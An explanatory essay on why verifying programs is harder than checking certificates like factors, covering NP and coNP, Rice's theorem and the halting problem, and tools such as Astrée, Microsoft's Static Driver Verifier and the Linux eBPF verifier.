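# Why verifying software falls short of the ideal that checking is easy

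## What it means to say that checking is easy

Software verification means checking that a program does what a precise statement of its task requires. Programmers read the code, run it on chosen inputs and sometimes prove theorems about it. Many people think this is easier than writing the program, and they often use code as the standard example of something easier to check than to produce. The idea draws on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. The theory defines precisely what makes an answer easy to check, and programs only partly fit that definition.

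### Factoring 8,051

In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls a school mathematics contest, around 1960, that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. The direct method, called trial division, is to try possible divisors in turn up to the square root, here about 90. If one tries only primes, the first 22 fail before 83 divides 8,051 exactly. There is also a trick, which is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and so equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Pomerance spent his first minutes looking for a trick, turned to trial division too late and missed the problem.

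Anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can check them without repeating the search, by multiplying them and comparing the product with the original number. The check is the same whether the solver found the factors by repeated division, by the trick or by guessing. Pomerance points out that, in general, when a factoring method gives d as a divisor of n, one can test directly whether d divides n, and so one doesn't need a theorem that the method always works.

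The gap between finding and checking widens quickly as numbers grow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, simple trial division takes a number of steps proportional to the number, while the space needed to write the number grows only with its digit count. Sixty binary digits can express a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

The factoring of RSA-260 shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a set of public challenges that test the security of RSA, an encryption scheme that depends on the difficulty of factoring. Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, obtained its two prime factors on 3 September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that the computation took about 4,900 days of work by graphics processors,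 spread over many machines, at an estimated cost of $414,000. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* gives both 130-digit factors, and a reader with an ordinary laptop can confirm them with one multiplication. In the same month Stephen Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored the larger RSA-896 with about 30 processor-years of computing, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026), and checking that result also takes one multiplication.

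Factoring is conjectured to be hard. Nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers or proved that none exists. In November 2026 rumours spread that Anthropic or OpenAI had found one, but *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that neither company had announced or published it. A fast method for finding the factors would leave checking them as easy as before.

### Certificates, NP and coNP

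Complexity theorists usually work with yes-or-no questions, such as "does 8,051 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?" They count a method as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such a method runs in polynomial time, and P is the class of questions that some polynomial-time method answers. In exponential time, by contrast, each extra digit multiplies the work.

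Stephen Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (2022) defines the class NP through a checking relation R(w, y), a fast test that takes a question w and proposed evidence y. A problem is in NP if, whenever the true answer to w is yes, some reasonably short y passes the test, and whenever the true answer is no, every y fails. A y that passes is called a certificate, which is evidence supplied with an answer that makes the answer quick to check. For the question about 8,051, the number 83 is a certificate.

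Cook's other main example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. The formula is built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". With 30 variables there are over a billion choices. But if the answer is yes, one successful choice is enough to prove it, because anyone can substitute the values and evaluate the formula.

A tautology is a formula that is true under every choice of values. If the question is whether a formula is a tautology, a "no" has a short certificate, namely one choice that makes the formula false. A "yes" has no obvious counterpart, since a list of a billion successful choices takes a long time to write and read. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates make up the class coNP, the mirror image of NP. Some tautologies, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", do have short proofs,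 but no one knows whether some proof system has short proofs for all of them. Cook notes that such a system exists if and only if NP and coNP are the same class. Theorists think the classes differ but have not proved it.

Factoring is an unusually favorable example because both "yes" and "no" answers have certificates. Suppose someone asks whether 8,051 has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than 83. The answer is no, and the complete factorization, 83 × 97, proves it because both factors are prime. A method that dates from 2004 can quickly test whether a number is prime. Most people who cite factoring to show that checking is easy have only the "yes" answers in mind, and few problems have "no" answers that are as easy to check.

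Complexity theorists put a problem in NP because its "yes" answers are easy to check, so checking those answers is easy by definition. Anyone who wants to apply this to another kind of work has to show that the work has the same structure.

### Programs, specifications and intent

A program is a set of written instructions that a computer can carry out. Suppose a shop takes a tenth off every order of 100 dollars or more. Its programmer writes a short program that takes the order total in cents and returns the amount due. If the total is more than 10,000, the program subtracts a tenth of it, rounded down to a whole cent. Otherwise it returns the total unchanged.

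A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and verification is checking that the program meets it. The shop's specification might require that, for every total from 0 to 1,000,000 in whole cents, the program return the total less one tenth (rounded down) if the total is at least 10,000, and the total unchanged otherwise. The shop's program does not meet this specification. It charges 100 dollars on an order of exactly 100 dollars, where the specification requires 90, because the programmer wrote "more than" instead of "at least".

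Intent is what the people who want the program need it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Validation is checking that the specification, and the program built to it, match that intent. Suppose the shop also sells gift cards. A customer can buy a 100-dollar card for 90 dollars and then spend it on a second order that earns the discount again. The owner never wanted this. Correcting "more than" to "at least" doesn't prevent it, and verification can't reveal it, because verification takes the specification as given.

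Tests and proofs are two ways to verify a program. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the output with the right one. For a total of 25,000 cents, the right output is 22,500, and even the faulty program passes. A proof is an argument from the program's text that covers every permitted input at once. The proof for the corrected program is short. If the total is below 10,000, the program returns it unchanged; otherwise, it subtracts a tenth. The specification requires the same result in both cases, and together they cover all 1,000,001 possible totals.

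### What easy checking needs

The factoring example works because three conditions hold together: an agreed criterion, a certificate, and a check that is sure to end.

Everyone agrees on what a factor is, so multiplying the proposed factors settles whether they are correct. Many other tasks have no such agreed criterion. Cook points out that a fast method for all NP problems would transform mathematics, because a computer can quickly recognize a valid formal proof. He extends the idea to designing aircraft wings, creating physical theories and composing music, but observes that the benefit in each of these fields depends on how far people can find an efficient way to recognize a good result.

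Whether checking is easier than producing can depend on what the producer hands over, even when the problem stays the same. Someone asked for a number that is the product of exactly two primes can pick 83 and 97, multiply them, and hand over 8,051. If they leave out the certificate, which here is the two factors, the person checking has to search for them, and that is harder than producing the number was. The search is a nuisance for 8,051. For RSA-260, Lu spent several hundred thousand dollars' worth of computing on it, although the number's makers had only needed to choose two primes and multiply. The check would have been trivial if they had sent the factors along with the number.

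Multiplication also ends after a number of steps that one can work out beforehand. By contrast, running a program to find out whether it ever stops may never give an answer. If the program stops after ten minutes, the answer is yes, but if it is still running after a year, the observer knows only that it did not stop within a year. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

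### The argument that code is easy to check

Code seems to meet these conditions better than almost anything else people make. The argument for treating it as easy to check has five premises:

1. The program is a complete text, so that every instruction it contains is open to inspection.
2. Correctness is a definite property, which a program either has or lacks.
3. Anyone can run the program cheaply and as often as they like.
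4. The criterion used in checking matches what people want.
5. The thing that people check is the thing that will run.

These are supposed to imply that a checker can establish that a program is correct with less effort than it took to write the program.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the contrast between software and other kinds of work. A programmer can quickly test many versions of the discount program and keep the one that works, and people who agree on what the program does will also agree on whether it is correct. A government considering a tax reform cannot try out many versions first, and people who agree on all of the reform's effects may still disagree on whether it was good.

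Premises 2 and 4 together supply the agreed criterion, because there is a fact about whether the program is correct and it is the fact people care about. Premise 3 makes each check easy, provided that the run ends. Premises 1 and 5 ensure that a result obtained at a programmer's desk still holds once the program is in use. Each of the five premises is open to challenge, but even someone who grants them all still lacks a certificate that a program is correct, which the conclusion requires.

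### Showing one failure and showing that there is none

Grant the premises, then, and make the case easier still. Suppose that the program accepts only inputs up to some modest length and always finishes quickly. Write P(x) for its output on input x, and S(x, y) for the statement that the specification allows output y on input x. Suppose too that S is quick to evaluate. Two claims about the program are then:

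- *It has a bug*: there is some x for which S(x, P(x)) is false.
- *It has no bugs*: for every x, S(x, P(x)) is true.

A bug has a short certificate, which is an input that makes the program fail. For the shop's program, that input is 10,000. Anyone who doubts the bug can run the program on 10,000 and see that it returns 10,000 instead of the 9,000 the specification requires. As with the factors of 8,051, it doesn't matter who found the input or how long the search took.

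Sometimes the certificate needs more than an input and the program's answer. If a program must return the *shortest* route through a list of cities, those two may not be enough to show a mistake, because finding the shortest route is hard. Adding a shorter route to the certificate proves that the program's answer is wrong.

A program is free of bugs only if it behaves correctly on every input. Checking whether a logical formula is a tautology is a special case of checking this, because a formula is a small program that takes true-or-false inputs and returns true or false. If the specification is that it must always return true, a failing input is a choice of values that makes the formula false, and the program is free of bugs exactly when the formula is a tautology. If every correct program of this kind had a short certificate of correctness that was quick to check, every tautology would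 have one too, and NP would equal coNP. The claim that correctness has no short certificate in general therefore rests on the conjecture that NP and coNP differ, which most specialists would be surprised to see fail.

In the factoring example, the answer people wanted came with its own evidence. With software, people want to know that the program is correct, but the answer that is easy to prove is that it is wrong. A reviewer who reports a bug can prove it in a line, but when a reviewer reports none, the program may be correct or the reviewer may have missed a bug.

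"In general" matters here because particular programs often have short proofs, as the corrected discount program does. But someone has to find the proof, and a short one may not exist. Trying every input is not much of a substitute. It works for the shop, where a computer can test all 1,000,001 totals in moments. But a program that takes two 64-bit whole numbers, an ordinary size in modern computers, has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years.

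Without limits on running time, a failing input is also not always enough to demonstrate a bug. If the bug is that the program runs forever on some input, no finite run can show this, so the input must come with an argument that the program never stops on it.

Pomerance's remark about factoring methods applies to someone who wants the factors of one number, since they can ignore the program that found the factors and check them by multiplying. But someone who wants to give that program to others, for use on numbers nobody has tried yet, needs to know whether it will always work, and multiplying the factors of one number only checks the program's result for that number.

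## Rice's theorem and why no program can judge all programs

Unlike the shop's program, many programs accept inputs of any length, such as lists or documents, and some run forever on certain inputs. The lack of a short certificate is only part of the difficulty of checking programs in general. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it does a given job.

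### What the theorem states

A semantic property depends only on what a program computes. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) requires that if two programs give the same outputs on the same inputs, and run forever on the same inputs, then either both have the property or neither does. "Sorts every list" is semantic because it doesn't depend on how the program is written. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

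Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, which means no algorithm can take the text of any program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the program has the property. The theorem assumes that programs can use as much memory as they need.

Rice's theorem applies even to very simple properties. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of adding one to a whole number. A beginner can write a program that does this in one line, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it does this. Meeting a specification that concerns only outputs is also a semantic property. So if some programs meet the specification and others don't, no algorithm can verify every program against it.

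In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) studied the sets of whole numbers that programs can list. He asked which classes of these sets an algorithm can recognize, given any program that lists a set. There are only two: the class that contains every listable set and the class that contains none. He concluded that no general method can extract any information from a program about the set it lists. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Henry G. Rice* lists his Syracuse University dissertation, which contained most of these results.

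### The halting problem

Rice's theorem follows from a result about the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual argument that no algorithm can do this. If some algorithm H could, a programmer could write a program Q that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Q then runs forever if H's answer is yes, and stops if it is no. When Q is run on its own text, it therefore stops if H's answer is that it won't, and runs forever if H's answer is that it will. H is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

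Most textbooks credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" doesn't appear in it. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is nearly the same problem. In 1952 Stephen Kleene published the argument about a program that examines itself, and in 1958 Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem". Hamkins and Nenu think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

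### A proof for sorting programs

A program has the property "sorts every list" if it correctly sorts every list of whole numbers. SORT is a program known to have this property. LOOP is a program that runs forever on every input, so it does not have the property.

Suppose that some checker C can take the text of any program and always determine correctly whether the program sorts every list. Anyone could then use C to find out whether a program A stops on an input i:

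1. Write a new program, T. When T receives a list, it first runs A on i and throws away the result. If that run ends, T runs SORT on the list and returns what SORT returns.
2. If A stops on i, T gives the same output as SORT on every list, only later. So T sorts every list.
3. If A runs forever on i, T never gets as far as the list. It returns nothing on any input, just like LOOP, and so it doesn't sort.
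4. Give the text of T to C. If C's answer is yes, A stops on i, and if the answer is no, A runs forever.

T takes a few lines to write, whatever A is, and nobody has to run it. C would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so C can't exist.

The same argument works for other properties. If LOOP lacks the property, we replace SORT with any program that has it. If LOOP has the property, as with "never returns an unsorted list", we replace SORT with a program that lacks it, and T then has the property exactly when A runs forever. The property must be semantic because steps 2 and 3 rely on T sharing it with any program that computes the same thing.

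Suppose, for example, that A goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is that there is no such number. T would still be a short program, but C would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether T sorts lists.

The same problem arises even for programs that always finish, as a small change to T shows. Given a list of n numbers, the new version, T2, runs A on i for at most n steps. If A has stopped by then, T2 returns an empty list, and otherwise it sorts the list correctly. T2 always finishes. If A never stops, T2 sorts every list. If A stops after a thousand steps, T2 sorts every list of up to 999 numbers and returns an empty list for anything longer. A checker would therefore solve the halting problem even if it only had to judge programs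 guaranteed to finish. Rice proved a version of his theorem for programs that always finish. He added that it holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which are, roughly, those that a program can compute when it fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop begins.

### Properties of the text and of the run

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, so a computer can still answer some other questions about every program. It can determine whether a program contains a loop by reading the text, and whether it halts within five steps on a given input by running it for five steps. Neither property is semantic. Two programs can both sort every list even if only one contains a loop, and adding a few useless instructions at the start can make any program miss the five-step limit without changing its output.

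Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, describes the distinction as one between what a program does and how it does it. Limits on time and memory concern how a program works, because one can always make it use more of either without changing its outputs. Rice's theorem therefore does not cover the property "sorts every list within a certain time".

Fox also points out that a property can be undecidable even if Rice's theorem doesn't cover it, such as sorting within a time limit. T2 takes only a little longer than SORT because it adds at most n steps of A. If the limit grows fast enough with the length of the list to allow for both, T2 sorts every list within the limit exactly when A never stops. A checker for this property would therefore also solve the halting problem.

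Fox was responding to work on artificial intelligence, including a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general, because a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem. Fox objects that the traits people want in a machine may depend partly on how it works, and that Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether such traits are decidable. This objection removes one argument that checking these traits is impossible, but doesn't provide a way to check them.

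### Three grades of difficulty

Some undecidable properties are harder than others. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives a stronger form of Rice's theorem, in which every non-trivial semantic property is at least as hard to recognize as either stopping on a given input or never stopping on it.

Suppose that an algorithm can always determine whether a single output is right. For sorting this is easy, because one only has to check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Because a program may now run forever, the earlier claims that it has a bug and that it has none turn into three claims about a program P:

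- *Some output is wrong*: there are an input x and a number of steps t such that P finishes on x within t steps and gives an output that the specification forbids.
- *No output is wrong*: for every x and every t, if P finishes on x within t steps, the specification allows its output.
- *Every input gets a right output*: for every x there is some t such that P finishes on x within t steps and gives an output that the specification allows.

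Logicians classify such claims in the arithmetical hierarchy by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" that comes before a condition a computer can check. The first claim uses only "there is", so it is Σ1. The second uses only "for every", so it is Π1. The third uses "for every" followed by "there is", so it is Π2.

A tester can confirm the first claim whenever it is true. The tester runs P on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on, so the search never gets stuck on an input that makes P run forever. If P gives a wrong output on any input, the search eventually finds it, and the input together with the number of steps is a certificate. If P never gives a wrong output, the search goes on forever, and the tester never has grounds to stop it. The halting problem belongs to the same grade, as Hamkins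 and Nenu explain, because a run that stops is itself the evidence that the program stops.

The second claim, that the program never gives a wrong output, is the negation of the first, so the same search refutes it whenever it is false. But no algorithm can confirm it whenever it is true. If one could, a tester could run it alongside the search for a wrong output. One of the two would always finish, which would decide a non-trivial semantic property and contradict Rice's theorem. The second claim is also weaker than it sounds, because it holds for programs like LOOP that never give any output.

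The third claim excludes LOOP and is closer to what people mean when they call a program correct. It is also harder to check than the other two, because P may fail by running forever, and to succeed it must be correct on infinitely many inputs. For a specification like sorting, no algorithm can confirm the third claim whenever it is true or refute it whenever it is false.

The third claim would be harder to check than the first two even with a device that solves the halting problem. A tester could settle the first two by using the device to find out whether the search for a wrong output ever stops. For the third, the tester could take the inputs one at a time, use the device to find out whether P stops on each, and check the output if it does. This would eventually expose any faulty program, but if P is correct, the tester would go on checking inputs forever. The central problem of Turing's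 1936 paper was whether a program will keep producing digits without end. This problem has the same form as the third claim, since a program does so if, for every number n, there is a step by which it has produced n digits. Hamkins and Nenu show that the problem is strictly harder than the halting problem.

### What finitely many observations can establish

The argument that code is easy to check began with the premise that a program is a complete text, open to inspection. But the Rice–Shapiro theorem shows that an algorithm that has to work on all programs cannot confirm far more about their behavior by reading the text than a person can by running them and writing down their outputs.

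The theorem concerns semantic properties that some algorithm can confirm for every program that has them, even if the algorithm runs forever on the programs that don't. If a program has such a property, some finite table of its inputs and outputs guarantees the property, meaning that every program that gives those outputs on those inputs has it too. So a person who ran the program for long enough could also confirm anything that the algorithm can confirm from the program's text.

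In 1953, Rice imagined preparing a list of finite sets of numbers, then running all programs at once and recording that a program has the property as soon as it has produced every number in one of those sets. If a program ever does this, it does so after a finite time. Rice conjectured that no general way of confirming properties could do more. Hay (1975), in *Rice Theorems for D.R.E. Sets*, credits the proof to McNaughton, Shapiro and Myhill, who found it independently.

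Some properties pass this test easily. A one-line table is enough to show that a program returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. One line is also enough to show that a program gives a wrong output, if the line records that output.

The property "sorts every list" fails the test. However many correctly sorted lists the table contains, another program gives exactly those outputs and runs forever on every other list. So no algorithm can confirm the correctness of every program that sorts every list.

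No algorithm can always confirm that a program gives no wrong outputs, even when this is true. LOOP has this property because it never gives an output, so its table of inputs and outputs is empty. If an algorithm could always confirm the property, every program that agrees with LOOP's table would have it too. Every program agrees with an empty table, but many programs give wrong outputs.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent someone from proving that SORT sorts every list. Such a proof is finite, and it establishes more than any table of SORT's outputs could, because it uses the details of SORT's text. The theorem rules out a single method that succeeds for every sorting program, including those written in ways nobody has thought of yet.

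### Two misreadings

Rice's theorem rules out a single method for telling what every program does from its source code, but particular programs can still be verified. Rice himself wrote that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions", and the proof for sorting even depends on a program, SORT, that someone has already shown to be correct. People sometimes take the theorem to mean that no program can be verified. A reader could easily draw that conclusion from the University of Bristol's lecture notes *Rice's theorem*, which call telling what a program does from its source code "either trivial or impossible".

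The misreading is common even among specialists. In 2011 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko wrote that "proving termination is not always impossible", where "termination" means halting. An editorial in Communications of the ACM, the computing society's magazine, played on readers' likely reaction that they must be wrong. They had not claimed to solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem allows a checker that is right whenever it gives a definite answer, as long as it may also answer "don't know".

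The other misreading, which Fox warns against, is that the theorem can show a particular program to be uncheckable. For any one program, the question of whether it sorts every list has a definite answer, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. This is true even of the version of T that depends on Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has proved which answer is right in that case, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether someone will.

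So the theorem does not show that a bank can't verify its payment software. The software may be too large to verify at a reasonable cost, or nobody may have written down what it is supposed to do, but the bank would need to show that separately. An app store that has to examine whatever developers send it is closer to the situation the theorem describes, although it can still reject any program it can't verify.

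## What program checkers can still decide

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that takes any program as input, always finishes, and is always right about what the program computes. Practical checkers instead return "don't know" for some programs, accept only programs in a restricted language, examine only short runs, or require the programmer to supply a proof.

A checker is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property it checks for. A checker that returns "don't know" for every program is sound but useless, so designers try to make that result rare.

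### Replacing numbers with ranges

In the 1970s Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a method for building sound checkers. Such a checker works through the program using rough descriptions of values that must cover every value that could occur. A simple description of a number is an interval, such as [0, 10] for anything from 0 to 10.

Suppose that x lies in [0, 10] and the program computes 1/(x − x + 1). The checker subtracts one interval from another by taking the smallest possible result, 0 − 10, and the largest, 10 − 0, so it puts x − x in [−10, 10] and x − x + 1 in [−9, 11]. The second interval contains 0, so the checker warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, because x − x is always 0 and the program always divides by 1. The checker raises it because intervals record the range of each quantity but not how one quantity depends on another.

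The mistake is at least safe, because the interval for a divisor includes every value the divisor can take, along with many it can't. If the interval excludes 0, no run of the program divides by zero there.

Loops need a further approximation. If a loop starts with i at 0 and adds 1 on each pass, the checker finds [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and could go on forever. After a few passes it therefore jumps to a much larger interval, such as everything from 0 upwards, a step called widening. Widening ensures the analysis ends, but it also causes false alarms.

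A checker can avoid some false alarms by describing a program's possible values in more detail. For example, it can track limits on the difference between two variables as well as on each variable alone. This takes more time and memory, and Rice's theorem implies that no such improvement will remove the false alarms for every program.

### Astrée on Airbus flight software

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée, a sound checker for C programs, in 2001. It looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a table. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 it proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. The analysis of the 132,000-line program took 80 minutes on a PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380's flight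 control software before that aircraft's first flight in April 2005.

General-purpose checkers raise far more false alarms. École Normale Supérieure puts their typical rate at one for every five to ten basic operations in the program. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. Astrée raises fewer partly because it handles a narrower range of programs. It doesn't accept recursion (functions that call themselves) or programs that request extra memory while running, and its developers built in knowledge of the calculations that control software typically performs.

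Getting to zero alarms can still take a lot of work. In *Astrée*, Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe checking another control program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first raised 467 alarms. Some came from widening. One routine had an input between about −5,000 and 6,700, and Astrée gave its output a range about 200 times as wide. When the program used the routine again on that output, the range grew to the largest that the number format allows. The engineers could not fix this, so Astrée's developers added a setting that made the tool widen half as often, which left 327 alarms.

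Many of these alarms had the same cause as the alarm about x − x. A routine divided by the difference between two neighboring entries in a table. Neighboring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had not retained the information that the two entries were neighbors, so its range for the difference included 0. The engineers set it to analyze each table position separately, and the number of alarms fell to 11.

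At least one of the remaining alarms was genuine. The program checked that two hardware inputs were both at least 25 and then divided by their sum, but such inputs can change between the check and the division. Delmas and Souyris report that they eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

The result depends on the information the engineers gave Astrée about the program's surroundings, including the range of every input and the maximum number of times the main loop would run. It also covers only run-time errors, such as division by zero and overflow, so a program that moved the rudder the wrong way would still pass if it had no such errors.

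Software that runs several tasks side by side has proved harder to check. France's national research agency, ANR, funded AstréeA, a successor to Astrée, for such programs. After four years, AstréeA could analyze all 1.6 million lines of an Airbus example, but it still raised many alarms.

### Microsoft's driver verifier

Device drivers are the programs that let an operating system control hardware. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2006) report in *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* that driver bugs caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP. Their tool, Static Driver Verifier, checks whether a driver follows Windows' rules for using the operating system.

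Its engine, SLAM, starts with a very rough version of the driver and adds detail only where needed. The rough version has only true-or-false variables, each standing for a fact about the driver. SLAM searches all of this version's runs for one that breaks a rule. If it finds none, the driver passes. Otherwise, SLAM checks whether the real driver could follow the same path.

Suppose a driver sets x to y, adds 1 to x, and breaks a rule if x then equals y + 2. The real driver never breaks the rule, because x is y + 1, but a rough version of the driver that records nothing about x can reach the violation. SLAM therefore makes the rough version track whether x = y + 2 and searches again. This process can repeat forever, so SLAM stops when it reaches a limit on time or memory.

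Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, report that a new engine cut false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for a widely used class of drivers. They ran the old and new engines on the same 69 drivers, where each check tests one driver against one rule:

| | Old engine, old rules | Old engine, new rules | New engine, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| Defects reported | 157 | 564 | 512 |
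| False defects | 31 | 51 | 2 |
| No useful result | 285 | 123 | 187 |

The headline figures appear to add percentages with different denominators. With the old engine and rules, 19.7% of the reported defects were false and 6% of all checks gave no useful result, which adds up to 25.7%. As a share of all checks, the two kinds of failure together fell from 6.7% to 3.3%, which is a clear improvement but much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

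With the rules held constant, the new engine reported far fewer false defects but left more checks without a useful result, partly because the old engine had passed some drivers by wrongly ruling out runs that could happen. In 64 checks, the old engine passed a driver and the new one ran out of time or memory. Ball and colleagues had strong evidence that the old engine's passes were unjustified but considered it unrealistic to investigate every case. They also tried a third engine, Yogi, which passed drivers in eight checks where the new engine found a real defect. So a checker that is sound in theory can still pass faulty programs if it has bugs.

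Microsoft required its own drivers to pass these checks before shipping them with Windows 7. The company has since stopped supporting the tool, and its *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* notes that the driver kit for Windows 24H2 doesn't include it. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* names CodeQL, which lets programmers search code as if it were a database, as the main replacement.

### Proving that a program stops

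Termination provers are checkers that try to show that a program always stops. They often look for a whole number that falls on every pass through a loop and can never go below zero. Euclid's method, for example, finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair with the second number and the remainder from dividing the first by the second. Starting from 48 and 18, this gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, where it stops. The second number always falls and can't become negative, so the method stops for every pair of positive whole numbers.

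A prover shows that the loop ends if it finds such a quantity, and can answer "don't know" if it doesn't. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko had provers of this kind in mind when they wrote that proving termination is not always impossible.

### Restricting the language

Another approach is to accept only programs written in a language that rules out certain faults. In many languages every value has a type, such as whole number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that tries to multiply a word by a number. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on the theory of verification, treats type checking as a kind of abstract interpretation, in which a type like "whole number" stands in for a value like 3. As with intervals, this loses detail, so a type checker will usually reject a program with an instruction to multiply a word by a number if 2 is greater than 3, even though the multiplication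 would never run.

Ordinary types also guarantee fairly little. A function whose return type is a whole number may still return the wrong number, or run forever and return nothing.

Some languages go further and guarantee that every program ends, for example by requiring each loop to count down to zero. These languages leave out some programs that would also have ended. We can list all the programs in such a language that take and return a whole number. Another program could take n, run the nth program on n, and add 1 to the result. It would always end, because every program on the list does. But it would differ from the first program on input 1, from the second on input 2, and so on, so it is not on the list, and the language can't express it.

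Knowing that a program ends also doesn't make its results much easier to verify, as the program T2 in the proof of Rice's theorem shows. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives another example, a program of two simple functions whose loops all count down. The program crashes only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The essay adds that a programmer could make any program end by limiting each loop to 2¹⁰⁰ passes. No one could wait that long, so the program would behave as before in practice and be no easier to verify.

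The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, lets users load small programs written in a restricted language called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program in the kernel could crash the whole machine. Before the kernel runs a program, a verifier follows its possible paths and tracks the range of values each variable could hold. It rejects the program unless it can prove that every path ends and that the program touches only memory it may use. Early versions of the verifier rejected all loops, while later ones accept loops they can prove will end. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite a safe program because the verifier can't prove that it is safe.

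### Checking runs up to a fixed length

Bounded checking examines every run up to some number of steps, or every input up to some size. Within that limit, a checker can be exact. It need not raise false alarms, and when it finds a failure, it can supply the failing run as a certificate.

Bounded checking doesn't rule out failures in longer runs, however. T2, for example, could pass a check of all lists of up to 999 numbers and still fail on every longer list. A bounded check can prove a program correct only if the limit covers every case, as with the shop's 1,000,001 order totals, or if someone proves that any failure would show up within the limit.

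The work grows quickly as the limit rises, because each extra yes-or-no choice during a run can double the number of possible runs. Many bounded checkers turn the question into a logical formula and give it to a satisfiability solver instead of trying the runs one by one. This often works well, but it can still take exponential time.

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* adapts the halting argument to show that no method can always tell, in noticeably fewer than n steps, whether a program stops within n steps. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the method on itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. Some programs are easy to predict, but a method that works for all of them must take roughly as long as running them.

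### Asking the author for a proof

A checker can also require every program to come with a formal proof that it meets its specification, which serves as the certificate of correctness that the program alone lacks. The checker then only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones, which always takes a finite time.

This leaves the author with the hard part, which is finding the proof. The proof may also be extremely long. As *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* points out, no computable formula can take the length of a program and give a limit on how long the shortest proof that the program stops could be, if it does stop. Such a formula would solve the halting problem, because one could try every proof up to the limit and, if none worked, conclude that the program never stops.

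Some correct programs can't be proved correct from the standard axioms of mathematics. One example is a program that derives one consequence after another from those axioms and stops if it reaches a contradiction. The essay compares one such program to 100 or 200 lines of Python. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops. But Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the program runs forever. A checker that accepts only proofs from these axioms could never approve the program, even though the program does what its author intended.

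Most software that people want to verify is nothing like this. The usual obstacle is the effort of producing the proof, and the proof also assumes that things like the compiler and the hardware work properly.

### Finding an assertion and checking one

Asking the author for a proof makes sense if it is easier to check a claim about a program than to find one. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, studied this question formally. They start with a set of possible assertions about programs, such as "every output lies between 1 and 5", and define two kinds of tool that must always finish:

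- An *analyser* takes a program and returns an assertion. It is sound if the assertion is always true of the program, and precise if it is also the strongest true assertion in the set.
- A *verifier* takes a program and an assertion, and answers "true" or "don't know". It is sound if it never answers "true" wrongly, and precise if it also confirms every true assertion.

A version of Rice's theorem applies to assertions about what a program computes. If a set of assertions includes at least one that holds for some programs but not others, no sound analyser or verifier for that set can be precise. If a sound verifier were precise, "don't know" would always mean that the assertion was false, so the verifier would decide a semantic property. A precise analyser would also decide it, because one could test whether the analyser's answer implied the assertion.

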